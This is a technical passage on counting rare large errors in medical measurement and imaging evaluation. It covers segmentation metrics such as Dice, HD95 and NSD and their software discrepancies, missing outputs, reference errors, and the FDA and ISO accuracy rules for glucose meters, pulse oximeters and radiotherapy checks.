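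Even the full curve leaves out some information. *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs* (2020) points out that the method treats errors in either direction as equally serious. If a radiologist would worry more about a tumour measured 6 mm too small than one measured 6 mm too large, the tester should draw a separate curve for each direction. The curve also shows how many cases failed but not which ones. Ten failures spread across ten hospitals look the same as ten failures at one hospital, and only separate curves for each site would show the difference. The far end of every curve is based on only a handful of cases, so a smooth line there can suggest more certainty than the test provides.

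## Defining a case and its error so that failures can be counted

To count failures, testers need a single error value for each case. In imaging, that value is usually already a summary, because software that outlines an organ can be right or wrong at thousands of points on one scan. The mean error is therefore averaged twice, first within each case and then across cases, and either step can hide a failure.

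The competition on skull X-rays had 38 landmarks per image and 150 test images. Suppose an entry placed every landmark 1 mm from its correct position, except one landmark in one patient, which it placed 20 mm away. The mean error for that patient would be 1.5 mm, and the mean over all 150 patients would be 1.003 mm. To count this failure, the tester has to treat each landmark as a case or score each patient by their worst landmark.

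### How a lesion can disappear inside one scan

An MRI scanner builds an image from a long series of signal measurements. To shorten the scan, some programs use only part of the measurements and have a neural network fill in the rest. The network can erase a real lesion or invent tissue that does not exist. Developers often score the result by its *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), a measure in decibels (dB) of how closely it matches an image made from the full set of measurements:

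$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{peak}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error over all voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels), and the peak is the highest possible brightness. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

Because the MSE is an average over the whole brain, a small region has little influence on it. Let a lesion fill a fraction $f$ of the volume, and let the squared error be $b$ outside the lesion and $r$ times as large inside it. Then

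$$\text{MSE} = (1-f)\,b + f\,r\,b = b\,[1+f(r-1)]$$

If the error inside the lesion were the same as elsewhere, the MSE would be $b$. The extra error therefore lowers the PSNR by $10\log_{10}[1+f(r-1)]$.

A lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, might have a volume of 100 mm³, which is one part in 14,000 of a 1.4-litre brain. If the squared error there is 100 times that elsewhere, the PSNR falls by 20 dB within the infarct but only 0.031 dB over the whole brain (0.036 dB for a 1.2-litre brain and 0.027 dB for a 1.6-litre one). *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also reports a change of about 0.03 dB for erasing an infarct of this size.

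These figures are calculated from an assumed error, not measured, and would change with that assumption. If the squared error were 1,000 times that of the background, the drop for the whole brain would be 0.30 dB. Mai and colleagues point out that such results show that a local error can go unrecorded, but not that it commonly does. Of the 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction they reviewed, they found only 18 that recorded both a score of this kind and an assessment by human readers on the same data. The true number may be higher, because they categorized the studies using titles, abstracts and index terms.

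Testers can avoid the problem by making each lesion a case. A lesion passes if a reader, or a mathematical model of a reader, can still detect it in the reconstructed image, and the tail failure rate is the share of lesions that fail. Researchers in other areas of medical imaging have long judged images by whether someone can perform a given task with them, but none of the 263 studies used a mathematical model of a reader. Testers need to count false lesions added by the reconstruction separately, using healthy scans as the cases.

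### Four scores for an outline

Software that outlines organs or tumours produces a mask, which marks every pixel as inside or outside the structure. Let $A$ be the reference mask and $B$ the software's mask. The *Dice score* is twice the area they share, divided by the sum of their areas:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The Dice score has no physical unit, and the same error in millimetres lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one. If an outline is 1 mm too large on every side, the Dice score is 0.98 for a square 100 mm wide but 0.68 for a square 5 mm wide. A single minimum Dice score for all organs therefore allows much larger errors in big organs than in small ones.

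The *Hausdorff distance* is in millimetres. To calculate it, the software

1. extracts the boundary of each mask;
2. measures the distance from every point on the reference boundary to the nearest point on the other boundary;
3. does the same in the opposite direction, starting from the software's boundary;
4. takes the largest of all these distances.

The *95th-percentile Hausdorff distance* (HD95) replaces the largest distance with the distance within which 95% of the boundary lies. The most common version calculates this distance separately in each direction and keeps the larger result.

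Despite its name, the *normalized surface distance* (NSD) is a proportion. The tester chooses a boundary tolerance, such as 2 mm, and the NSD is the fraction of the two boundaries' combined length that lies within that tolerance of the other boundary. In three dimensions, surface area replaces length. The NSD is 1 if both boundaries lie entirely within the tolerance. Choosing the tolerance is a separate problem, and the tester also has to set a minimum NSD for a case to pass.

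Suppose the reference is a square 100 mm wide, and the software's version matches it except for an added spike, 9 mm long and 1 mm wide, in the middle of one side. The reference boundary is 400 mm long and the software's is 418 mm.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | $2\times10{,}000 / (10{,}000+10{,}009)$ | 0.9996 |
| Hausdorff distance | Distance from the tip of the spike to the square | 9 mm |
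| HD95 | The spike accounts for 19 mm of 418 mm, or 4.5% of the boundary | 0 mm |
| NSD at 2 mm | $(400+403)/(400+418)$ | 0.982 |

With a tolerance of 5 mm, this case fails on Hausdorff distance but gets a perfect result on HD95. HD95 is the wrong error for this test if a 9 mm spike could harm the patient, but Hausdorff distance would produce failures that don't matter if spikes are harmless specks that a technician deletes. The distances from the reference to the software's boundary are all 0.5 mm or less, so the spike only shows up if the test also measures from the software's boundary to the reference.

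### HD95 is a percentile of points, not of patients

HD95 measures boundary error within one case, and a study that reports a mean HD95 has still averaged across patients. Readers can easily mistake HD95 for a measure of error in the worst 5% of patients.

| Reported result | Summary inside each case | Summary across cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean HD95 | 95th percentile | Mean |
| 95th percentile of HD95 | 95th percentile | 95th percentile |
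| Share of cases with HD95 above 5 mm | 95th percentile | Tail failure rate |
| Share of cases with Hausdorff distance above 5 mm | Maximum | Tail failure rate |

Sieradzki, Koszela and colleagues (2026) report percentiles at both levels in *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs*. They tested three AI models that outline whatever object the user marks with a point or a box around it, using 1,309 vertebrae in 144 spine X-rays. The table shows the share of vertebrae where the model's outline barely matched the reference, and the spread of HD95 across vertebrae.

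| Model and type of mark | Failure rate | Median HD95 | 95th percentile of HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-ViT-Huge, box | 0.7% | 4.3 mm | 11.0 mm |
| SAM2-Hiera-Large, box | 0.4% | 5.6 mm | 11.8 mm |
| SAM-ViT-Huge, point | 81.6% | 155.1 mm | 400.4 mm |
| SAM2-Hiera-Large, point | 81.1% | 167.7 mm | 421.9 mm |
| MedSAM-ViT-Base, point | 51.8% | 35.1 mm | 266.1 mm |

With a point prompt, most failures of SAM-ViT-Huge and SAM2-Hiera-Large were outlines that covered the vertebra but spread far beyond it. With a box prompt, SAM-ViT-Huge had an HD95 above 11.0 mm for about one vertebra in 20, which cannot be inferred from the median of 4.3 mm. Each model proposes three outlines per vertebra. The failure rates are based on the outline the model rated highest, as in real use, but the distances are based on the one closest to the reference. A user without the reference could not identify that outline,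 so the 11.0 mm figure is optimistic.

The definition of failure is also very lenient. A vertebra fails if the area shared by the two masks is less than a tenth of their combined area, which corresponds to a Dice score below 0.18. The researchers derived the boxes from the reference masks, so each box fitted its vertebra tightly, and the vertebra always filled at least 46% of it. Colouring in every box completely, without any AI, would therefore have produced no failures. A failure rate of 0.7% is thus weak evidence that the outlines are good enough to use.

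### The same outlines in different software

The best-known guidance on choosing among these scores is *Metrics Reloaded*, which a consortium including Maier-Hein published in 2024. In a companion paper on pitfalls, the consortium warned that programs extract a mask's boundary in different ways, but gave no specific advice on resolving the differences.

*Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) compared 11 open-source programs that calculate segmentation metrics, using 80 pairs of tumour outlines from mammograms and 1,559 pairs of organ outlines from head and neck scans. The programs' Dice scores differed negligibly. Their Hausdorff distances also mostly agreed, except for those from one program that ignored the physical size of the pixels.

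HD95 varied much more. Of the eight programs that calculate it, four take the larger of the two directional percentiles, three pool the distances from both directions, and one, Plastimatch, averages the two percentiles. If the percentile is 2 mm in one direction and 40 mm in the other, the first rule gives 40 mm and Plastimatch's gives 21 mm. On the organ outlines, with 1 mm voxels, Plastimatch's mean HD95 was 1.80 mm lower than that of the benchmark, Google DeepMind's program, and EvaluateSegmentation's was 2.96 mm higher. A developer could therefore change the mean HD95 by almost 5 mm by switching between these two programs, without changing the outlines. In the worst case, Plastimatch's result was 115 mm too low.

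Programs can also disagree when they use the same rule. *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) presents a program that treats a boundary as connected line segments or triangles instead of separate points. For one pair of tumour outlines, the software that accompanies the *Metrics Reloaded* guidelines gave an HD95 84.8 mm lower than MeshMetrics did. Google DeepMind's program differed from MeshMetrics by only 0.03 mm on the same pair, so an error in MeshMetrics is unlikely to explain the 84.8 mm difference.

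The discrepancy arose because the *Metrics Reloaded* software gives every boundary point equal weight, although a point at a corner, for example, represents a longer stretch of boundary than a point on a flat side. One of the two masks also consisted of several separate pieces. These facts can combine to produce a large error. Suppose the main piece has 480 boundary points, all close to the other outline, and a stray piece 85 mm away has 24.

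- With equal weights, the stray piece makes up $24/504 = 4.8\%$ of the boundary, so HD95 ignores it and stays small.
- If each point on the main piece represents 1.0 mm of boundary and each point on the stray piece represents 1.2 mm, the stray piece makes up $28.8/508.8 = 5.7\%$, and HD95 jumps to about 85 mm.

HD95 can jump in this way whenever close to 5% of a boundary is badly placed, just as a percentile across patients can jump when the share of bad cases is near the cutoff. The 84.8 mm discrepancy is an extreme result on coarse, 1 mm pixels. With 0.07 mm pixels, a common size in mammography, the largest understatement was 1.68 mm.

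Coarse voxels also cause problems for NSD. With 2 mm voxels, programs that measure from point to point cannot return a distance between zero and 2 mm. At a boundary tolerance of 2 mm, Google DeepMind's program gave NSD scores that were on average 3.6 percentage points higher than MeshMetrics' scores, and up to 18.6 points higher in a single case. The score became stable only when the tolerance was several times the voxel size.

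Podobnik and Vrtovec did not calculate failure rates, but an error of tens of millimetres can easily turn a failure into a pass. In an earlier comparison, they recommended that researchers report the name and version of their software. Testers who also keep the masks can recalculate the failure rate if someone later finds a fault in the software.

### Choosing the unit that fails

A single test can give very different failure rates depending on whether a case is a structure, a scan or a patient. Suppose software outlines 20 structures in each patient and fails on 1% of them. If the failures are independent, the share of patients with at least one failure is

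$$1-(1-0.01)^{20} = 18.2\%$$

Twenty structures per patient is a realistic number, since the head and neck scans in the software comparison had up to 30 organs each. With 20 structures, the software could fail on only about 0.05% of individual structures to keep the failure rate at 1% of patients.

Failures are seldom independent, because a blurred scan can spoil many outlines at once. If each of 20 structures fails in 1% of patients, the share of patients with at least one failure could be anywhere from 1%, if all the structures always fail together, to 20%, if no patient has more than one failure. The tester therefore can't calculate the rate per patient from the rate per structure alone, and has to count patients directly.

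In the vertebra study, SAM-ViT-Huge failed on 0.7% of vertebrae, or about nine, when it had a box to work from. Each of the 144 X-rays showed between 2 and 16 vertebrae, so the failures could have been in as few as one X-ray (0.7% of X-rays) or as many as nine (6%). A doctor needs the rate per X-ray when measuring the curve of a whole spine, but the rate per vertebra when checking a single fractured one.

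The case should be whatever the user relies on when making a decision. If a treatment plan uses all 20 outlines and an error in any one could harm the patient, the case is the patient, and it counts as a failure when any outline fails. If only five of the outlines affect the plan, the rule should cover only those five, because counting failures in the other 15 would raise the failure rate without reflecting any added harm. The rule can also set different tolerances for different organs. Defining cases as whole patients leaves fewer cases to test, which makes a small failure rate harder to estimate. Counting each structure as a separate case does not solve that problem if structures in the same patient tend to fail together.

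### Missing outputs and excluded scans

A segmentation program that finds nothing produces an empty mask, which has no boundary from which to measure a distance. Podobnik and Vrtovec checked what each program for computing the Hausdorff distance returns when exactly one of the two masks is empty. The last column of the table shows what happens if a tester simply counts the results above 5 mm.

| Software | Result for one empty mask | Effect on the count |
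|---|---|---|
| seg-metrics | 0 | The missed organ passes with a perfect score |
| MISeval | An arbitrary positive number | The missed organ may pass or fail |
| Metrics Reloaded, MONAI | "Not a number", with a warning | The missed organ usually passes, because most programming languages treat "not a number > 5" as false |
| Google DeepMind, pymia | Infinity | The missed organ fails |
| MedPy, SimpleITK, EvaluateSegmentation | An error message | The calculation stops, or the tester's code skips the case |

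Testers should check for empty masks before they calculate any distance. If the reference mask contains a structure and the software's mask is empty, the case fails. If both masks are empty, the case passes because the software correctly found nothing. However, many scans without the structure can make the overall failure rate look low, so testers should also report the failure rate among scans that contain it.

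Sometimes the software fails to process a scan at all. In *AortaExplorer*, Paulsen, Juul and colleagues (2026) describe a program that measures the diameter of the aorta, the body's main artery, on CT scans. Of 7,627 abdominal scans, the program failed on 127 (1.67%) and processed 7,471. The paper does not account for the other 29. Of the processed scans, 7,275 had a manual measurement for comparison, and the mean error reported for the lower abdominal aorta, 1.77 mm, is based only on these.

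The failed runs have no effect on that average, but they could make up most of the failures. Suppose that 1% of the processed scans, or about 75, had an error above the tolerance. Someone who looked only at the accuracy table would see that 1%, but adding the 127 failed runs would bring the total to 202, or 2.6% of all 7,627 scans. If the 29 unexplained scans were failures too, the rate would be 3.0%.

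Paulsen and colleagues found that in the vast majority of the 127 failures, hospital staff had labelled the scan incorrectly or the aorta was not fully in view, so these failures were arguably not the program's fault. A test of the measurement method can reasonably exclude such scans, provided that someone identifies them from the scan alone, without knowing how the program performed. But a hospital would still receive such scans and would want to know how often the program gives no measurement. In one public collection of aorta scans, the program failed on 7 of 56.

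A missing result is usually less dangerous than a wrong one, because staff can see that they need to measure by hand. AortaExplorer discards a diameter and issues a warning when the cross-section of the artery looks too elongated. This is sensible, but a developer could also refuse every difficult scan, so the tester should report the shares of missing and wrong outputs separately, along with their total. The tester should also state how many processed scans lack a manual measurement (196 here), since these are neither passes nor failures.

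The AortaExplorer table also gives the share of scans for which the difference between the program and the human reader lies outside a certain range, which was 5.20% for the lower abdominal aorta. This share is not a tail failure rate, which needs a tolerance that does not depend on the test results. The range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean difference, so it widens when the errors are more spread out. If the differences are normally distributed, about 5% of them fall outside the range, however large they are. A cruder version of the program had a mean error of 3.11 mm instead of 1.77 mm, yet the share outside its range was almost the same, at 5.25%.

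### When the reference is wrong

A wrong reference can make a correct output look like a failure. In one AortaExplorer scan, the human reader recorded a diameter of 16.1 mm and the program measured 27.4 mm, an apparent error of 11.3 mm. The patient had an aneurysm, a local bulge in the artery. The program measured the bulge because it reports the largest diameter in each section. The human measured a normal stretch nearby, as the study's instructions required, but did not report the aneurysm separately. Paulsen and colleagues inspected the outliers and found this was the most frequent cause of large discrepancies.

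A wrong reference can also hide a failure if the reader and the software make the same mistake. This is more likely when the software was trained on outlines drawn by the same readers. Experts who re-read only the apparent failures will miss these cases.

Suppose a test has 1,000 scans and the software is truly wrong on 30, a failure rate of 3.0%. On five of those 30, the reader made the same mistake, so they count as passes. On another 15 scans, the software is right and the reader is wrong, so they count as failures. The test therefore records 25 + 15 = 40 failures, or 4.0%. If experts re-read those 40 and correctly clear the 15 that the software got right, the reported rate falls to 2.5%, below the true rate. Re-reading brings the result closer to the truth here, but it could make the result worse if the reader had shared more of the software's mistakes. Re-reading only the failures can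 never raise the rate, because the experts don't recheck the passes.

The same bias occurs even without serious mistakes, because two careful readings of the same scan differ slightly. Suppose 40 scans have errors just above the tolerance and 40 just below it, and a second reading would move a quarter of each group to the other side of the tolerance. If experts re-read all 80 scans, ten failures become passes and ten passes become failures, so there are still 40 failures. If they re-read only the failures, the number of failures drops to 30.

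The safest approach is to re-read every case, or none. If re-reading every case is too expensive, experts can re-read all the failures and a random sample of the passes, without seeing the software's output or knowing which group a scan came from. If they re-read one pass in four, each new failure they find among the passes counts as four failures. In the example with 1,000 scans, they would re-read 240 of the 960 passes and find on average only one or two of the five hidden failures, so the corrected rate would be rough. The tester should publish the corrected rate next to the original, with the number of cases that changed from pass to failure and from failure to pass.

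## Medical rules that fix a tolerance and a pass rate

Once every case has a single error, a rule for deciding whether a device is good enough needs a tolerance and a *permitted failure rate*, which is the highest tail failure rate the rule allows. Medical standards usually give a pass rate instead of a permitted failure rate. For example, a rule that 95% of blood glucose readings must lie within 15% of the laboratory value has a tolerance of 15% and a permitted failure rate of 5%.

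### Limits of agreement

Medical researchers who compare a new way of measuring something with an established one often report *limits of agreement*. Bland and Altman (1986) popularised the method in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. For each patient, the researcher subtracts the established measurement from the new one and keeps the sign. If $\bar d$ is the mean of these differences and $s$ is their standard deviation, the limits are

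$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s$$

The range in the AortaExplorer table is of this kind and contains about 95% of the differences if they are normally distributed. To judge a method, researchers must compare the limits with a tolerance, and Bland and Altman advised deciding beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable in practice. With a tolerance of 5 mm, limits of −3 mm and +4 mm would pass.

This comparison can go wrong when a few errors are very large. Suppose that of 100 measurements, 49 are 1 mm too high, 49 are 1 mm too low, one is 10 mm too high and one is 10 mm too low. The mean difference is zero, the standard deviation is 1.73 mm, and the limits of agreement are ±3.4 mm, which is within the 5 mm tolerance. If the differences were normally distributed with this standard deviation, 0.4% would be larger than 5 mm in either direction, and only about one in five million would be larger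 than 9 mm. The true share is 2% in both cases.

In a later paper, *Measuring agreement in method comparison studies* (1999), Bland and Altman described an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The researcher can calculate the share of differences beyond a chosen size, or find the size that a chosen share of differences exceeds.

### Coverage probability and the total deviation index

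The statistician Lawrence Lin gave these two quantities names. The *coverage probability* is the pass rate at a given tolerance, and the *total deviation index* is the tolerance at a given pass rate. If $D$ is the signed difference for a randomly chosen case, $\tau$ is the tolerance and $p$ is the pass rate, then

$$\text{CP}(\tau) = P(|D| \le \tau)$$

$$\text{TDI}_p = \text{the smallest } \tau \text{ for which } P(|D| \le \tau) \ge p$$

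The tail failure rate is $1-\text{CP}(\tau)$, and the total deviation index at 95% is the 95th percentile error. A rule can set a limit on either.

Lin also gave formulas for estimating both quantities from a mean and a standard deviation, assuming the differences are normally distributed. When the bias is small, the total deviation index is about 1.96 times the root-mean-square error at 95% and about 2.58 times at 99%. In the example with two 10 mm errors, the root-mean-square error is 1.73 mm, so the formula gives 4.4 mm at 99%, while the real value is 10 mm. The formulas make better use of a small test if the differences are normal, but counting the failures is safer for a rule about rare errors.

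### Home blood glucose meters

Many people with diabetes measure their blood glucose with a portable meter and adjust their insulin dose according to the result. A reading that is too high can lead to an insulin overdose or hide a dangerously low glucose level. To test a meter, researchers compare its readings with those of a laboratory method.

The main international standard is ISO 15197, *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (2013), from the International Organization for Standardization. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own guidance for home glucose meters in September 2020. The limits are in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL) or in per cent of the laboratory value.

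| Rule | Tolerance | Required pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2003 edition | ±15 mg/dL below 75 mg/dL, ±20% from 75 mg/dL up | 95% |
| ISO, 2013 edition, first criterion | ±15 mg/dL below 100 mg/dL, ±15% from 100 mg/dL up | 95% |
| ISO, 2013 edition, second criterion | Zones A and B of an error grid | 99% |
| FDA, 2020, first criterion | ±15% at all levels | 95% |
| FDA, 2020, second criterion | ±20% at all levels | 99% |

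The 2003 edition did not limit the size of the error in the 5% of readings allowed outside the tolerance. A meter could pass even if one reading in 20 showed 300 mg/dL for a patient whose true level was 50 mg/dL. The second criterion in the 2013 edition closes most of this gap. ISO (2013) described the change as extending the standard from 95% to 99% of results.

The error grid is a chart with the laboratory value on one axis and the meter's reading on the other. Its five zones are based on a 1994 survey of 100 endocrinologists. An error in zone A would not change what the patient does. An error in zone B would change the treatment but have little or no effect on the patient's health. The risk rises from zone C to zone E. According to the standard, the grid records opinion rather than measured harm, and doctors today might draw it differently.

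The tolerance also reflects what manufacturers could achieve. According to the standard, the committee had no clinical evidence that more accurate meters lead to better health, but its medical experts considered this a logical assumption. Some manufacturers objected that meters had reached the limit of their accuracy and that stricter rules would make them harder to use. The committee weighed the desirable accuracy against the technology of the time, so ±15% is a compromise and not a level at which harm is known to begin.

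### Why low and high glucose have different limits

A percentage tolerance is very narrow at low glucose. At 300 mg/dL, 15% is 45 mg/dL, but at 50 mg/dL it is only 7.5 mg/dL. A meter's error does not necessarily shrink in proportion, and the FDA accepts that some meters cannot stay within 15% at very low levels. A fixed tolerance is instead narrow at high glucose, where 15 mg/dL is only 5% of a 300 mg/dL reading. The ISO standard therefore uses a fixed limit for low values and a percentage for high ones.

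The 2013 edition moved the changeover from 75 to 100 mg/dL because the two limits, 15 mg/dL and 15%, are equal at 100 mg/dL. If the changeover had stayed at 75 mg/dL, the tolerance would have dropped from 15 to 11.25 mg/dL as glucose rose past that point.

But a fixed limit is loose at low glucose, where a mistake can be most dangerous. At 50 mg/dL, ISO's tolerance of 15 mg/dL is 30% of the true value, twice what the FDA recommends. The FDA considers the ISO criteria insufficient to protect home users, partly because the standard doesn't adequately address performance at low glucose. If a meter can't stay within 15% at very low levels, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer raise the bottom of the meter's stated range and have the meter show a message such as "LOW" instead of a number below it. The range should normally still cover at least 50 to 400 mg/dL.

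The composition of the ISO test supports the FDA's objection. Testers take 200 readings from each of three batches of test strips, and each batch has to pass the first criterion separately. Only 5% of the samples, or 10 readings per batch, have glucose levels of 50 mg/dL or less, and the permitted failure rate is also 5%. A meter that read 20 mg/dL too high on every one of these samples could therefore pass if its other readings were good. It would also meet the second criterion, because a reading 20 mg/dL too high is still in zone A when the true value is between 30 and 50 mg/dL. According to the standard, there are too few samples to judge each glucose range separately.

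The FDA recommends a study with at least 350 people who prick their own fingers and use the blood glucose meter with only the draft instructions. With exactly 350 results, at most 17 can be off by more than 15%, and at most three by more than 20%. These limits apply to the observed results, and three failures in 350 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.2%. The manufacturer must also report error messages and missing results, and explain why each error above 20% would not endanger users if similar errors occurred across billions of tests.

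Neither document has the force of law by itself. The FDA's guidance is non-binding, and the agency may clear a meter that misses the criteria if other features make up for it. ISO last confirmed its 2013 edition in 2018 and still listed it as current in June 2026. A revision is under way. The comment period on a committee draft closed on 12 March 2026, according to *In vitro diagnostic test systems*, a listing by Albania's standards body, DPS.

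Researchers don't always report results against both of the ISO limits. The review *Use of Continuous Glucose Monitors in Exercise Research Studies* describes one study that gave the pass rate only for values of 100 mg/dL and above, and another that gave only a combined percentage, which doesn't show how the sensor performed at low glucose.

### Continuous glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor uses a sensor to measure glucose every few minutes, and some models send their readings directly to an insulin pump. The FDA's binding requirements for monitors that connect to other devices are in section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA first applied them to the Dexcom G6 in 2018 and published the rule as *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). A new device that does not meet them falls into the highest-risk class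 and needs full premarket approval. In April 2026, the FDA still listed these monitors under the same section.

For adults, the rule sets these limits on the difference between the monitor and a laboratory measurement:

| Reading on the monitor | Tolerance | Required pass rate | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | Above 85% | 15% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±40 mg/dL | Above 98% | 2% |
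| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±15% | Above 70% | 30% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±40% | Above 99% | 1% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | Above 80% | 20% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±40% | Above 99% | 1% |
| All readings | ±20% | Above 87% | 13% |

For each range, the rule limits how many readings can miss a narrow tolerance and sets a much lower limit for a wide one. Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, up to 30% of readings can be off by more than 15%, but no more than 1% can be off by more than 40%. The rule therefore caps the curve of failure rate against tolerance at two points.

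To meet these limits, the manufacturer has to show that the lower confidence bound on the pass rate, not just the observed rate, exceeds the required rate. This bound is the lowest true pass rate still compatible with the study at 95% confidence. Equivalently, the upper confidence bound on the tail failure rate must be below the permitted failure rate. If 99.2% of readings are within 40% in a small study, the monitor can fail because the true rate might be below 99%. A larger study with the same result could pass.

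The rule also allows no monitor reading in the study to be below 70 mg/dL when the laboratory value is above 180 mg/dL, or above 180 mg/dL when the laboratory value is below 70 mg/dL. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, and a similar limit applies to readings that show glucose falling when it is really rising.

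The FDA sets its glucose ranges by the monitor's reading, whereas the ISO standard for home meters uses the laboratory value. The FDA's choice suits a patient who sees only the reading and wants to know how far to trust it, but low values that the monitor misses can go unnoticed. Suppose a study contains 10,000 readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and in 60 of them the monitor shows 120 mg/dL when the true level is 50 mg/dL. These serious errors are only 0.6% of the readings in that range. But if the monitor correctly detects another 240 low values, it has missed 60 of 300, or 20%. The outright bans do not apply either, because 120 mg/dL is not above 180 mg/dL. The manufacturer must describe the rate of missed alerts in the labelling, but the rule sets no maximum for it.

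A separate requirement covers missing readings. The manufacturer must show that the sensor's readings have no gaps long enough to stop a connected device, such as an insulin pump, from working as intended. It must also report how often gaps occur and how long they last.

### Pulse oximeters and hidden low oxygen

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or an earlobe to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA judges these devices by their root-mean-square error against arterial blood samples. For the common finger-clip type, this error should be at most 3 percentage points for saturations between 70% and 100%.

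This limit permits many errors larger than 3 points. If the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, a device exactly at the limit is within 3 points of the true value in about 68% of readings and within 5.9 points in 95%. It reads more than 4 points too high about 9% of the time. That can matter a lot when an oximeter shows 92%, because the patient's true value might be below 88%.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. One group of patients was receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital, and the other was in intensive care at 178 hospitals. For readings between 92% and 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%.

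| Patients | Black patients with hidden low oxygen | White patients with hidden low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 11.7% (88 of 749 readings) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778 readings) |
| 178 hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The difference is roughly threefold in both sets of patients. The study used each patient's recorded race rather than measured skin colour, so it can't show exactly how the error depends on pigmentation. Some patients' oxygen levels will also have changed between the two measurements, which probably raised the rate in both groups but is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

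A pooled root-mean-square error can easily hide a difference of this kind. Suppose 85% of the readings in a test come from people for whom the error is 2 points, and 15% come from people for whom it is 6 points. The pooled figure is

$$\sqrt{0.85\times 2^2 + 0.15\times 6^2} = 2.97$$

and the device passes. If the errors are normal and unbiased in each group, the device reads more than 4 points too high in about 2% of readings in the larger group and 25% in the smaller one. Reporting a tail failure rate would not reveal this either if the tester pooled the groups. The tester has to count failures separately for each group, preferably among the readings on which doctors rely.

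In January 2025, the FDA proposed new recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, the draft calls for more participants in clinical studies and for evidence on whether a device performs differently across groups. It does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, including many in pharmacies. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that more than 50 organisations and individuals had commented. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, argued that the FDA had increased the testing without sufficient reason.

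In April 2026, the FDA still marked the document as a draft that was not for implementation. The draft will replace the 2013 guidance only when the FDA finalises it.

### Radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, hospital staff often align scans taken on different days or with different machines to see where the tumour is in relation to the organs around it. In 2017, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) published recommendations for checking the alignment software in its Task Group 132 report. One test uses artificial scans in which the correct alignment is known at every voxel. For software that can stretch and bend one scan to match another, the report suggests that 95% of voxels should be within 2 mm and that no error should reach 5 mm.

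This rule has a tolerance, a pass rate and a maximum, but its pass rate is a share of the voxels in one pair of scans. For real patients, nobody knows the correct position of every voxel, so the report relies on landmarks that experts can find in both scans. It recommends an error no larger than the longest side of a voxel, typically 2 to 3 mm. It does not set the share of patients who must meet that limit, so a hospital that wants a failure rate per patient has to choose the pass rate.

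A second AAPM report, from Task Group 218 in 2018, concerns the radiation dose. Many treatments use beams whose shape and strength vary, and physicists check a plan by delivering it to a detector before they treat the patient. They then compare the measured dose at each point with the planned dose, using the *gamma index*:

$$\gamma = \min\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta r}{2\text{ mm}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta D}{3\%}\right)^2}$$

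Here $\Delta r$ is the distance from the measured point to a point in the plan, $\Delta D$ is the difference between their doses, and the minimum is over all points in the plan. A measured point passes if $\gamma$ is no more than 1. A dose 3% too high at exactly the right place passes, as does the correct dose displaced by 2 mm. The report recommends that at least 95% of points pass, and that staff act if the pass rate is below 90%.

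A high pass rate does not guarantee that the errors are harmless. If the detector has 2,000 points, 100 can fail, and all of them could be next to the spinal cord. The rule also does not limit how far the dose at those points can be from the planned dose. The report defines the 3% relative to a high reference dose for the whole plan, not the local dose. In an area that should receive a fifth of the reference dose, a 3% difference is therefore 15% of the local dose.

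*Per-beam, planar IMRT QA passing rates do not predict clinically relevant patient dose errors* (Nelms, Zhen and Tomé, 2011) introduced known errors into treatment plans and compared each plan's pass rate with the change in dose to the patient's organs. The two were only weakly related, and some plans with high pass rates had large dose errors. The study predates the Task Group 218 limits, but those limits are still based on counting points on a detector. A physicist who wants to protect a particular organ, such as the spinal cord, needs a tolerance for the dose to that organ.

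### Measurements from medical images

The closest imaging equivalents to the glucose standards are documents called profiles from the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), which the Radiological Society of North America founded in 2007. A profile specifies how to take a scan and make a measurement, and how precise the result should be if everyone follows the instructions.

QIBA's profile for tumour volume on CT, for example, says how much a measured volume must change before a doctor can be 95% confident that the tumour has really changed. The threshold is 24% for tumours 50 to 100 mm across and 39% for those 10 to 34 mm across. It comes from the *repeatability coefficient*, the difference that two measurements of an unchanged tumour should stay within 95% of the time:

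$$\text{repeatability coefficient} = 1.96\sqrt{2}\,\times\,\text{standard deviation of repeated measurements}$$

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for error in both measurements. For tumour volumes, the standard deviation is a percentage of the volume. The coefficient is the 95% total deviation index for a pair of measurements, assuming normally distributed errors, so it shares the weakness of the limits of agreement. A few badly wrong outlines could leave the threshold almost unchanged. The threshold also describes the measurement's precision, not how large an error a patient can safely tolerate. If a treatment decision depends on a 20% change in the volume of a small tumour, a measurement that meets the profile is still too imprecise.

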